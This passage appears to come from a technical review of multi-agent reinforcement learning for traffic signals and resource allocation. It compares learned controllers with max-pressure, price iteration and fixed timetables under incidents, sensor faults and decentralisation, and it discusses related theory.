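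These agents did not experience a peak hour in training. However, they observed queue lengths, and random early decisions probably produced long queues even at constant demand, so the test conditions may have been less new to them than they would appear from the demand figures. The result still supports learning, because MOVA and Surtrac are products designed for varying traffic and are much stronger baselines than a fixed timetable. All the junctions were isolated, so the study does not show how well several such agents would work together.

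*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026) measured distribution shift directly. The researchers trained two PPO controllers for one four-way junction, one on a single pattern of origins and destinations (A) and the other on three (A, B and C). Patterns D, E and F appeared only in the tests. The researchers measured the difference between any two patterns with an index borrowed from image comparison, on which identical patterns score 0. The largest difference, 0.603, was between A and D.

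The researchers compared the learned policies with actuated control, whose timings they optimised afresh for each test pattern. Actuated control therefore had information about the new demand that the learned policies lacked. On pattern A, both policies still reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. On pattern E, which differs from A by only 0.216, both policies did better than actuated control for most movements.

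On pattern D, the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both turning left and going straight on. The controller trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements, including the busier ones. It did slightly worse on two left turns with 60 vehicles per hour each, because it was rewarded for minimising total delay, and serving a small flow reduces that total only a little.

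Training on three patterns took longer, with rewards settling after about 1,250 episodes instead of 500, but it barely reduced performance on pattern A. It also made the test easier, because D differs from B by only 0.349. An operator should therefore include in training something fairly close to every pattern the junction might face. That is feasible for rush hours and weekends, which past counts describe, but much harder for unusual events. The experiment also assumed accurate vehicle counts in every lane, and it tested reinforcement learning rather than MARL because it used only one junction.

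### Road incidents

Besides changing the amount of traffic, an incident removes road capacity and leads drivers to take other routes, so unfamiliar queues form at junctions far from the blockage. Nguyen and colleagues built a test bed called T-REX on the SUMO simulator to reproduce these effects. In each simulated hour with incidents, two incidents block one or more lanes at random places. Drivers learn of them from the radio, roadside signs, their phones or the sight of a queue, and each then decides whether to take another route. Those who drive past slow to about 8 km/h and change lanes early.

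The study covers a 4×4 grid and four networks from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. It tests independent Q-learning, IPPO and two learning methods with some coordination between junctions, MPLight and FMA2C. MPLight trains one shared Q-network, whose inputs and reward come from the queue differences used in max-pressure control. In FMA2C, regional "manager" agents set goals for the agents at individual junctions. The study compares these four methods with max-pressure, the greedy rule, a fixed timetable and a controller that picks phases at random.

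In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained every method five times in normal traffic and five times with incidents. The following table gives average travel times in seconds, without and with incidents, for four of the networks.

| Controller | Grid (16 junctions) | Cologne corridor (3) | Cologne region (8) | Ingolstadt region (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 115 / 129 | 295 / 309 |
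| Max-pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 92 / 108 | 551 / 551 |
| Greedy | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 85 / 93 | 302 / 334 |
| Independent Q-learning | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 86 / 102 | 243 / 263 |
| MPLight | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 99 / 107 | 285 / 307 |
| IPPO | 224 / 271 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 178 | 310 / 337 |
| FMA2C | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 98 / 109 | 253 / 282 |

On the grid, independent Q-learning and the greedy rule had almost equal travel times in normal traffic, at 145.79 and 145.41 seconds. With incidents, travel time rose by 32% to 191.92 seconds under Q-learning and by 11% to 160.78 seconds under the greedy rule. The greedy rule, which has no memory, model or training, thus adapted better than agents that had trained on incidents. The figures favour the learners, since they are averages over each method's best run of consecutive training episodes (10 for the Q-learning methods and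 100 for the other two).

A simple controller also performed best in both Cologne networks, with and without incidents. In the corridor, the best controller was the fixed timetable, which does not react to anything.

The study's strongest evidence for learning comes from the Ingolstadt region. Independent Q-learning had the shortest travel times there, and incidents lengthened them by only 8%. With incidents, it was 21% faster than the greedy rule and 15% faster than the timetable. Its lead over max-pressure was much larger but means less, because max-pressure was slower than choosing phases at random. Max-pressure took 551 seconds, while random phases took 327 without incidents and 349 with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that irregular real networks leave more room for a learned policy to improve on simple rules, which are enough on a uniform grid. The Cologne results fit this only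 partly, since those networks are also real and irregular.

These figures describe agents during training. In a second experiment, the researchers froze policies from three of the methods and ran each for 100 episodes, leaving out IPPO because it had overfitted. On the grid, independent Q-learning trained without incidents averaged 152 seconds in normal traffic and 235 with incidents, a rise of 54%. Max-pressure's average rose from 161 to 194 seconds, or 20%.

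Including incidents in training did not reliably help. Across the four networks above, policies trained with incidents beat those trained without them in six of twelve comparisons, all tested with incidents. FMA2C benefited every time, while independent Q-learning benefited only in the Cologne region. On the grid, the Q-learning policy trained with incidents was even slower in normal traffic (254 seconds) than with incidents (239). Nguyen and colleagues think that such policies overfit to the places and times of the blockages in their training. In the March 2026 study, by contrast, three demand patterns were enough to improve robustness. The difference may be that there are far more ways to block a network than to load one junction.

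At least one frozen policy beat max-pressure under incidents in each of the four networks, but the winning combination of method and training was different each time: MPLight trained with incidents on the grid, FMA2C trained with incidents in the Cologne corridor, MPLight trained without them in the Cologne region, and independent Q-learning trained without them in the Ingolstadt region. An operator would have to choose a combination before the first incident. Results also varied widely between episodes, and this experiment did not include the greedy rule, the strongest baseline on the grid.

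One common measure of robustness used in the study, the relative increase in travel time between training and testing, can mislead. By this measure, FMA2C trained without incidents was more robust on the grid than independent Q-learning, with an increase of 24% against 61%. Yet its travel time under incidents was longer, at 269 seconds against 235. A controller that is slow in all conditions shows only a small increase. In the main experiment, travel time under random control rose by only 5%.

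### From the simulator to the street

Simulators also differ from real streets in ordinary conditions. To find out which differences matter, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and installed them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They used ten networks from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, with 1 to 16 signals each. After calibration, the same policy produced average travel times in the two simulators that differed by between 0.3 and 19 seconds. The researchers then introduced 33 mismatches, one at a time:

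- 16 in sensing: random errors in the readings, dead detectors, detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres before the stop line, and combinations of these
- 4 in timing: a requested phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late
- 5 in signal rules: the real controller enforces minimum green times and, in most of these settings, forbids some phase changes
- 4 in driving: lightly and heavily loaded vehicles, rain and snow
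- 4 in the objective: the operator weighs queues, delay, emissions, safety or fairness differently from the training reward

The controllers were a deep Q-network and PressLight, a learned controller related to max-pressure. Both did worse under every type of mismatch, and delays before a phase change did the most damage. With a delay of 60 seconds and a decision every 10 seconds, six decisions are waiting to take effect at any time, so the agent chooses each phase based on queues that will have changed before the phase begins. Restrictions on phase changes did much less harm. Losses tended to be largest in the most congested networks.

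Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies. The best ones for delays predict the traffic state when the phase starts and choose the phase accordingly. These removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a 20-second delay and the real one was up to 60 seconds. Training under the delay without such a prediction helped far less. For restricted phase changes, the best combination was training on randomly generated signal rules with action masking during operation.

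No remedy worked everywhere for the other mismatches. Domain randomisation, for example, varies the conditions at random during training. At the 16 junctions in Tempe, with detectors that were short-range, noisy and partly broken all at once, it reduced the Q-network's average travel time from 433 to 170 seconds. At a single junction in Ingolstadt with detectors that reached 100 metres, it raised travel time from 36 to 154 seconds. When detectors failed, the controller often performed worse with even the best remedy than with none. When the objective changed, only a method that estimated the operator's hidden priorities improved on the original policy, and its design guaranteed that it could not do worse.

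Remedies that estimated what had changed, such as the true count behind a faulty reading, tended to recover more performance than those that tried to make the policy insensitive to change. Re-optimisation with forecasts also estimates the state and predicts the effect of pending actions, so the most effective remedies bring back part of the model that a learned policy was meant to do without.

Al Rafi and colleagues also ran max-pressure and a fixed timetable under the same conditions. The table below gives average travel times in seconds for Tempe, where the Q-network averaged 82 seconds with no mismatch. The "best remedy" is whichever remedy did best in each row, which an operator could not know beforehand.

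| Mismatch (Tempe, 16 junctions) | Q-network | Q-network with best remedy | Max-pressure | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in readings, standard deviation 20 | 283 | 130 | 98 | 133 |
| Detectors reach only 10 metres | 866 | 403 | 507 | 133 |
| Each detector dead with probability 0.2 | 90 | 111 | 106 | 133 |
| Each detector dead with probability 0.7 | 421 | 362 | 789 | 133 |
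| Rain | 107 | 101 | 118 | 153 |
| Snow | 142 | 132 | 160 | 162 |

The ranking of the controllers depends on the type of sensor fault. Max-pressure handled noisy readings much better than the Q-network without a remedy, and at the highest noise level it was faster in eight of the ten networks. With a fifth of the detectors dead, which is close to the share in the freeway study, the Q-network was faster in seven of ten. A dead detector in these tests reports an empty lane, so max-pressure may leave the cars there waiting. In the Cologne corridor, a 5% failure probability raised max-pressure's average to 1,257 seconds, compared with 144 for the Q-network and 169 for the timetable. The timetable doesn't use detectors, so sensor faults cannot affect it, and in Tempe it performed by far the best whenever the detectors were nearly useless.

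Each figure in the experiment comes from one random seed, so small differences may be chance, and the scores for the remedies average their five best evaluations. The study's "real world" is a second simulator, to which the researchers added mismatches they already knew about. A real street would combine several mismatches, including some that nobody thought of.

### Learning after installation

MARL differs from a fixed feedback rule because it can continue to learn. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three methods in normal traffic, then letting them keep learning in traffic with incidents. The two Q-learning methods had 100 more one-hour episodes, and FMA2C had 1,400.

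On the grid, average travel time under independent Q-learning jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 after the move. It then fell gradually but remained erratic. Since a frozen policy of the same type averaged 235 seconds with incidents, much of the jump probably came from the learning itself, through exploratory actions or bad updates. Travel times under MPLight and FMA2C rose less at first, by about 60 and 25 seconds, but both methods got worse as they continued to learn.

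In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight did not settle even in normal traffic and deteriorated further after the move. Independent Q-learning fluctuated heavily and failed to adapt. Only FMA2C clearly succeeded, continuing to improve until it levelled off at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule and 309 for the fixed timetable. Its frozen counterpart, trained without incidents, had averaged 366 seconds, so learning on the job seems to have saved about a minute per trip. However, the frozen Q-learning policy, which had also never seen an incident, did better still, averaging 285 seconds.

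Part of the measured instability comes from the incidents. On the grid, Nguyen and colleagues found that travel time under independent Q-learning typically changed by about 3 seconds from one training episode to the next in normal traffic, and by about 29 seconds with incidents. But incidents differ in severity, and travel time under max-pressure, which does not learn, had a standard deviation of about 20 seconds across incident episodes. With that spread, independent episodes would differ by about 28 seconds from one to the next. When an agent learns on a real road, it is similarly hard to tell whether a bad hour is due to its latest update or to an incident such as a lorry blocking two lanes.

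Learning at anything like the speed in these experiments is also too slow to help with a blockage while it lasts. FMA2C's 1,400 hours amount to 58 days of continuous traffic with some 2,800 incidents, whereas a half-hour blockage, with a decision every 10 seconds, gives each junction only 180 decisions before the road clears. Such learning could at best prepare the agents for later blockages, or follow slow changes such as a new housing estate, for which engineers would otherwise re-time the signals. In a network, each agent also has to cope with changes caused by its neighbours' learning.

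Some of the methods in *Sim2Signal* are a compromise between freezing a policy and letting it learn freely. They collect up to 100 episodes of data from the deployment site, correct the simulator or estimate what has changed, and retrain the policy in the simulator. This keeps most exploratory actions off the road and lets an engineer test the new policy before installing it. In the tests with altered driving behaviour, most of these methods recovered part of the lost performance, but domain randomisation, which used no data from the site, recovered about as much.

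## Decentralisation: who decides, who trains and who sees what

"Decentralised" can refer to who makes the decisions, who does the training or who holds the information. The most common form of MARL decentralises only the decisions. Hady and colleagues argue that classical methods suit decentralised systems poorly because they rely on a central controller with information about the whole system, but some classical methods also decentralise the decisions, and two of them have proofs of what they achieve.

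### Three meanings of "decentralised"

With decentralised execution, each agent chooses its own actions from local observations. With decentralised training, each agent also learns from its own experience, and no central computer collects data from the whole team. Information is dispersed when different parties hold the facts a good allocation depends on and cannot or will not share them. In the bandwidth example, each user knows its own weight, but nobody knows all three.

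| Arrangement | Decentralised execution | Decentralised training | Can private information stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | No | No | No |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Yes | No | Only after training |
| Independent learning with parameter sharing | Yes | No | Only after training |
| Independent learning with a team reward | Yes | Yes, except that every agent receives the team's result | Mostly |
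| Independent learning with local rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Centralised training with decentralised execution is the only arrangement that requires a separate training phase, which Amato notes usually takes place in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that this dependence on central infrastructure may rule the method out where data are private. One such setting is a local energy market, where households can trade electricity with their neighbours. In *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for these markets, agents trained this way learn offline in a central simulator where they can see one another's states and actions. Making such a simulator realistic requires collecting or estimating each household's electricity use.

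If agents must be trained in a simulator, learning is unnecessary for simple problems, because whoever builds the simulator already knows enough to solve them. A simulator of the three bandwidth users must contain their weights, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate the best division directly. Learning in a simulator makes more sense when a system is easy to simulate but hard to optimise, such as a road network.

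Independent learning needs no simulator, but it may still need a central system to calculate the reward. In the version Amato describes, each agent learns from its own observations and actions, plus the reward of the whole team. If this reward is minus the number of queuing cars in a city, some system has to add up all the queues and send the total to every junction after each step. Local rewards avoid this, but agents may then push their queues onto their neighbours.

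Labels in the literature are not always reliable. The multi-agent transformer, a 2022 method, chooses the agents' actions one after another, using all the agents' observations and the actions already chosen. According to Amato, researchers often class it as centralised training with decentralised execution, even though it needs a central controller during execution.

### The claim that classical methods are centralised

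Hady and colleagues describe linear programming as inherently centralised because it assumes a single entity that knows all resources, constraints and objectives. They make the same claim about classical methods in general.

The description fits much existing technology. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, note that most early adaptive signal systems were centralised or hierarchical. The communication and computation they need grow with the network, and a central failure can disrupt coordination across a large area. Engineers responded first with decentralised rules that involve no learning, and only later with learning agents. In their survey, Hady and colleagues count non-cooperative game theory, in which every user makes its own choice, among the classical methods.

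### Price iteration

In the bandwidth example, a price of 0.5 per unit leads the three users to ask for the best division without telling the operator their weights. To find this price, the operator announces a price λ, adds up the users' requests and adjusts the price in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(total demand − 10)),

where η is the step size. User i asks for wᵢ/λ units, so total demand is 5/λ. With a starting price of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the rounds go as follows.

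| Price | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.750 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.583 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 8.57 |
| 0.512 | 1.95 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 9.77 |
| 0.500 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.99 |

In the first round, for example, demand is 5 units below capacity, so the price falls by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. One more round brings demand to 10.00.

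This procedure is called dual decomposition. It starts from the central problem and moves the capacity limit into the objective:

L(x, λ) = [w₁ ln(x₁) − λx₁] + [w₂ ln(x₂) − λx₂] + [w₃ ln(x₃) − λx₃] + 10λ.

Each bracket contains only one user's amount, so for a given price the users can maximise L separately. Let g(λ) be the maximum they reach. For any division within the limit, L is at least as large as total utility, so g(λ) is never below the best achievable utility. With diminishing returns, the two are equal at the lowest point of g. The slope of g is 10 minus total demand, so each price change is a step downhill towards that point.

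The iteration converges to the best division under these conditions:

- Every user has diminishing returns, so each price leads to one definite demand and some price makes total demand equal to capacity.
- The step size is less than 2 divided by the rate at which demand falls as the price rises. Here that rate is 5/λ², or 20 at the final price of 0.5, so η must be below 0.1 for the price to settle there.
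- Users take the price as given. A large user that knows its own demand pushes up the price may ask for less than it wants.
- Weights and capacity change slowly compared with the rounds of the iteration.

The step size of 0.05 happens to be ideal in this example. A round that starts at price λ ends at a distance of (λ − 0.5)²/λ from the final price, and this distance shrinks very quickly once it is small. With a step size of 0.01, the distance falls by only about a fifth per round near the end. With 0.12, the price never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.36 and 0.84, while total demand alternates between about 14.1 and 5.9 units.

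Price iteration therefore works with dispersed information and needs no training. Users decide for themselves, and the operator needs only their total demand, which it may be able to measure as the load on the link. Setting the price is still a central task, but a network can divide it up by setting each link's price from that link's load alone. Each user then pays the sum of the link prices along its route.

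The exchange does not keep the weights secret, though. An operator who sees individual requests and knows that the utilities are logarithmic can find a user's weight by multiplying that user's demand by the price.

### Max-pressure control

Price iteration finds the best division for a single period, whereas max-pressure control deals with queues that carry over from one decision to the next. Tassiulas and Ephremides introduced max-pressure control in 1992 for radio networks that pass data packets from node to node. Each node compares its own queue with that of the next node, and the network activates the links with the largest differences. According to Al Asif and colleagues, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues in 2012 and Varaiya in 2013 independently adapted the idea to traffic signals.

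In traffic, a movement takes cars from road l to road m. If x(l, m) cars are waiting to make it, its weight is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − (sum over next roads p of r(m, p) · x(m, p)),

where r(m, p) is the share of cars on road m that continue to road p. The sum is therefore the average queue that a car will join after the junction. The pressure of a phase is the sum of w(l, m) · c(l, m) over the movements it serves, where c(l, m) is the saturation flow, the number of cars that can leave per second of green. At each decision, the phase with the highest pressure gets green.

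Suppose a junction has two phases, each serving a single movement.

| | North–south | East–west |
|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting | 20 | 12 |
| Queues on the next road (share of cars joining each) | 24 (1/2) and 12 (1/2) | 4 (3/4) and 8 (1/4) |
| Average queue ahead | 18 | 5 |
| Weight | 2 | 7 |
| Saturation flow | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pressure | 2 | 3.5 |

The east–west phase gets green because the north–south cars would only join another long queue. This holds even though fewer cars are waiting east–west and they leave at half the rate. The decision requires counts only from the junction's own approaches and the roads that lead away from it.

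Varaiya proved that the max-pressure rule has maximum stability, meaning that it keeps the long-run average queue finite for every feasible demand, without knowing the arrival rates. Demand is feasible if some division of green time gives every movement more capacity than it needs on average. For example, if 0.4 cars per second arrive from the north and south, that phase needs more than 40% of the time. If 0.25 arrive from the east and west, that phase needs more than 50%. These minimums total 90%, so the demand is feasible. If east–west arrivals rise to 0.32 per second, the total becomes 104% and no controller can stop the queues from growing.

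The proof tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths. When a car leaves a queue of x cars and joins one of y, the sum changes by

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2.

If y is the average queue ahead, this is also the expected change when the car's next turn is random. In the example, each north–south car lowers the sum by 2 on average and each east–west car by 12. When queues are long, the phase with the highest pressure reduces the sum fastest. For any feasible demand, the expected change per step is then at most k − ε|X|, where |X| measures the combined size of the queues and k and ε are positive constants. Long queues therefore tend to shrink, and the long-run average of |X| is at most k/ε.

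A finite average can still be large, because ε gets smaller as demand approaches capacity. The theorem does not cover travel time or delay. A fixed timetable with the right green shares would also keep the queues finite, so the advantage of max-pressure is that nobody needs to know those shares in advance.

### When the assumptions of max-pressure fail

The theorem assumes that each turning movement has its own queue, that cars reach the next queue immediately, and that turning shares are known and constant. At many real junctions, turning movements share lanes, and drivers change their routes when a road is blocked. If nine tenths of the north–south cars in the example turned towards the queue of 24, instead of half, the average queue ahead would be 22.8 and the correct weight would be −2.8 instead of 2. If a tenth of each hour is also lost to yellow and all-red periods between phases, the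 demand that needed 90% of the time is no longer feasible.

The most damaging assumption is that queues have unlimited space. A real road fills up, and the queue then blocks the junction behind it, which traffic engineers call spillback. Suppose 60 cars are waiting to enter a short road that holds 25 cars and is full. This movement has a weight of 60 − 25 = 35. If the crossing traffic has a weight of 30 and all saturation flows are equal, max-pressure gives green to the blocked cars. None of them can move, so the controller may make the same choice at the next decision while the crossing queue grows. The proof does not apply here because it assumes that a green light always lets waiting cars through, up to the saturation flow.

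One remedy is to divide each queue by the capacity of its road. If the long road has room for 100 cars, the blocked movement's weight becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the crossing traffic gets green as long as its own weight is higher. Al Asif and colleagues report that this scaling can give small roads too much green time when traffic is light, and that Gregoire and colleagues designed a pressure formula in 2015 to correct this. In 2019, Li and Jabari proved maximum stability for a version that gives more weight to cars near the junction. This version accounts for limited space on roads inside the network, but not on the roads leading into it. Their controller needs the traffic density along the whole of each road, which Xu and colleagues later estimated from ordinary detectors at both ends.

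Some versions have also run on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues cite a field trial in which a controller based on travel times rather than queues cut average travel time by 4% compared with an optimised timetable.

### Where learning has room

These two methods refute the general claim that decentralised problems call for MARL. They leave room for learning where their own conditions fail.

Prices can fail to produce the best allocation in problems without diminishing returns. Suppose three computing jobs compete for 10 processors. Job A needs 6 and is worth 12, while jobs B and C need 5 each and are worth 9 each. The best choice is to run B and C, for a total of 18. But A is worth 2 per processor and the others only 1.8, so any single price per processor low enough for B and C is also low enough for A. At a price of 1.9, only A is worth running, and 4 processors stay idle. At 1.7, all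 three jobs are worth running, and they need 16 processors. A learning agent could in principle find the best allocation by trial and error, and an integer program could find it given all the data.

Other problems have no usable price. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) describes a wireless network in which each user can reach only some of the access points. Data packets arrive at random and expire after a deadline. At each step, a user sends its oldest packet to one access point or waits. If two users choose the same access point, neither packet gets through. Announcing a price and waiting for replies could take longer than sending the packet.

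Multi-agent learning may also help when a system's dynamics are unknown. Qu and colleagues note that existing analytical methods for such networks typically need inputs such as the packet arrival rate, while their algorithm learns from experience. They make the same point about max-pressure, which needs turning shares and saturation flows. The argument is weaker for traffic because engineers can estimate both from counts.

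Max-pressure compares only the current queues, so it ignores a group of cars that will reach the junction in 20 seconds. Reinforcement learning accounts for later rewards, as does re-optimisation with forecasts if its model is good enough. Learning therefore has the most to offer where delayed effects matter and there is either no usable model or only a simulator.

### The difficulty of decentralised problems

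A Dec-POMDP is a description of a problem rather than a method for solving it, though Hady and colleagues list Dec-POMDP methods among the strengths of MARL. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, an online reissue of the conference version of their 2002 journal article), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. A single agent with a partial view faces a PSPACE-complete problem, which exact methods can solve in exponential time in the worst case, compared with doubly exponential time for a Dec-POMDP.

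The proof turns an NEXP-complete puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover an n × n grid with square tiles, given rules about which types may be horizontal or vertical neighbours. In the task, the environment picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile type for its position. The reward is −1 if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, and 0 otherwise. The agents are sure to avoid the penalty only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling. For n = 1,024, revealing the positions takes 40 steps, but each policy has to specify a tile for more than a million positions.

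If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a probability for each possible state. Agents with different observations have no such shared summary, so each agent's best action depends on what the others may have seen. If a channel makes all observations public, the problem becomes centralised again.

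Some decentralised problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified classes with complexity ranging from NEXP down to P. It also gave algorithms that find the best joint policy in polynomial time for some problems in which the agents work towards specified goals.

The hardness result applies to both learned and classical methods. MARL algorithms avoid it by producing policies that are not guaranteed to be optimal, while max-pressure only targets stability, a much weaker goal than the shortest possible delay.

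### When distant agents matter little

In many networks, agents affect one another mainly through their neighbours. Qu and colleagues study a model in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on its own and its neighbours' current states. Each agent receives a local reward between 0 and r̄, and the team maximises the average of these rewards with discount factor γ. Suppose two situations differ only in the states and actions of agents more than κ links away from agent i. The difference needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent i, and by then the discount factor has shrunk the rewards it can affect. The two values of agent i's Q-function therefore differ by at most

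r̄ · γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

This limit falls exponentially with distance, but it can be loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Q-values lie between 0 and 10. The limit is 5.3 for agents more than 5 links away and 1.1 for those more than 20 links away. With γ = 0.99, Q-values can reach 100, and the limit for agents more than 5 links away is 94. Qu and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for systems in which each agent's state soon becomes independent of where it started.

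Because distant agents matter less, each agent's critic can ignore everything outside its neighbourhood. Suppose 25 agents on a square grid each have two states and two actions. A full table of Q-values has 4²⁵ entries, or about 10¹⁵, while a table for an agent and its four direct neighbours has 1,024. If the neighbourhood extends two steps across the grid (κ = 2), it includes up to 13 agents and the table has up to 67 million entries. In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, agents exchange data within this neighbourhood during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own state alone. Training this way requires less communication than fully centralised training, and with κ = 0 it amounts to independent learning.

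Their theorem shows that the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes can barely improve. That policy can still be far from the best local policy, and the theorem does not compare it with a central controller.

*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first bound on that comparison. Each agent sees the states of all agents within κ links. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between the best policy of this kind and the best central policy is at most a constant divided by (κ + 1)^μ, where μ is larger when neighbours influence one another less.

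The assumptions are very restrictive. The discount factor must be below 0.8, although Zhang and colleagues think this limit is an artefact of the proof and report that their algorithm also worked above it in simulation. The objective must also include a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agents' choices are. With two actions per agent, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.5, the weight on this bonus must be at least 109. In a single decision between actions whose rewards differ by 1, the best policy would then choose the better action only 50.2% of the time. It is not surprising that agents lose little by not seeing the whole network when the best policy is almost random.

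The influence condition is also hard to meet in queueing systems. It limits how strongly an agent's own state and action, and the states of its neighbours, can change the probabilities of its next state. Each influence is measured from 0 to 1, and the total must be below 0.5. But a road with 20 waiting cars and an empty road will have completely different queues a few seconds later, so the road's own state alone scores 1. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) relies on a similar condition, with a limit of 1, to prove exponential decay without discounting, so neither proof applies to road traffic. The paper's condition is sufficient but not necessary, however, and the researchers found decay in many randomly generated problems.

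Even when distant agents matter little, local learning can stop at a poor policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose *a* or *b*. They earn 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. If each chooses *a* less than a third of the time, choosing it more often lowers the average reward unless the other agent does the same. Both therefore drift towards *b* and end up with 1 instead of 2. A central learner that can choose the pair (*a*, *a*) directly does not have this problem.

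The other example concerns an agent that controls a machine without seeing its state. The machine can be on the left, in the middle or on the right, and it earns 1 per step unless it is in the middle. The action "left" moves it one place to the left, or leaves it where it is if it is already on the left, and "right" does the reverse. If the agent picks each action half the time, the machine earns 2/3 per step on average. The gradient is zero for this policy, because the benefit of choosing "left" more often when the machine is on the left cancels the harm when it is on the right. Yet choosing "left" only a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, or about 0.77. The even split is the worst policy, and random variation in the data would soon move a real learner away from it. Still, the example proves that a zero gradient does not guarantee that an agent is doing the best it can.

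Zhang and colleagues show that a strong enough entropy bonus removes such traps, so that learning approaches the best policy for the modified objective. Their proof requires a bonus large enough to make this objective concave, with a single peak, and a bonus that large lowers the reward. In the game with actions a and b, the objective becomes concave at a bonus weight of 0.75. At the optimum for that weight, each agent chooses action a about 91% of the time, and the average reward is 1.66 instead of 2. A weight of 0.33 would remove the trap here with an average reward of 1.99, but the proof does not cover that weight.

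They also tested how much of the network a critic should cover, on lines and grids of up to 64 simulated maintenance units. On lines, with 16 numbers to summarise each neighbourhood, critics that covered only direct neighbours led to an average reward of 0.676 per unit, compared with 0.392 for critics that reached three links away. With 32 numbers, the difference disappeared. A wider view thus helps only if the critic has enough capacity to use it. None of these results shows how much performance is lost through local control in a realistic network. Researchers have to measure that case by case, as Bhustali and colleagues did for maintenance planning.

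## Heterogeneous agents: different abilities, different interests

According to Hady and colleagues, classical methods are limited to uniform models, while MARL can learn a specialised policy for each agent. Whether this is an advantage depends on how the agents differ. If they have different abilities or local conditions, ordinary mathematical programs can already account for that. Having agents behave differently is essential to the team's success in some tasks and harmful in others. If the agents' interests conflict, the system needs rules about incentives, which training alone does not provide.

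### Kinds of difference

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define five ways in which two agents can differ:

- observation: they would see different things in the same situation
- response: the same situation and joint action change their own states differently
- effect: their states and actions change the rest of the system differently
- objective: they have different reward functions
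- policy: they would act differently on the same observation

Observation, response and effect cover the agents' abilities and local conditions, but these don't determine whether the agents need different policies. Two identical robots guarding two doors must behave differently. Agents that differ can often follow the same rule, as in the bandwidth example, where each user asks for its own weight divided by the price and all three can share one policy that takes the weight and the price as inputs. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to a model of an economy, using a single network to represent all the agents, with each one's productivity as an input.

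### Unlike agents in classical methods

The allocation problem in Hady and colleagues' own survey gives each user separate limits lᵢ and uᵢ, and a separable objective gives each user a separate benefit function fᵢ. A team of unlike robots needs only a few more coefficients. Let aᵢₖ be 1 if robot i has skill k and 0 otherwise, and let bⱼₖ be the number of robots with skill k that task j requires. If zᵢⱼ is 1 when the planner sends robot i to task j, the requirement is

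a₁ₖz₁ⱼ + … + aₙₖzₙⱼ ≥ bⱼₖ for every task j and skill k.

Classical methods therefore do not need uniform agents, but differences between agents can make a problem much larger. A planner choosing how many of ten identical robots to send to a task has 11 options, but if the robots all differ, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible teams. Classical methods also need adjustments to balance competing goals, but this is a weaker argument for MARL, because its designer also has to decide how much each goal counts in the reward.

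Approximate classical methods can handle the larger problems. *Fast Near-Optimal Heterogeneous Task Allocation via Flow Decomposition* (Solovey, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) splits a problem with different kinds of robots into several problems, each with identical robots. Its algorithm guarantees at least half the best possible reward, and in simulation it was several orders of magnitude faster than an integer program. A greedy method in *Heterogeneous Coalition Formation and Scheduling with Multi-Skilled Robots* (2023) produced plans with an objective value about twice the minimum, but ran about 100,000 times as fast as the exact solver. It planned for 32 robots, 64 skills and 1,024 tasks in under a minute. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly groups robots and tasks into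 small clusters and optimises each cluster. Because robots stay in the same cluster as their current tasks, no round can reduce the total benefit, though the method can get stuck at a suboptimal assignment.

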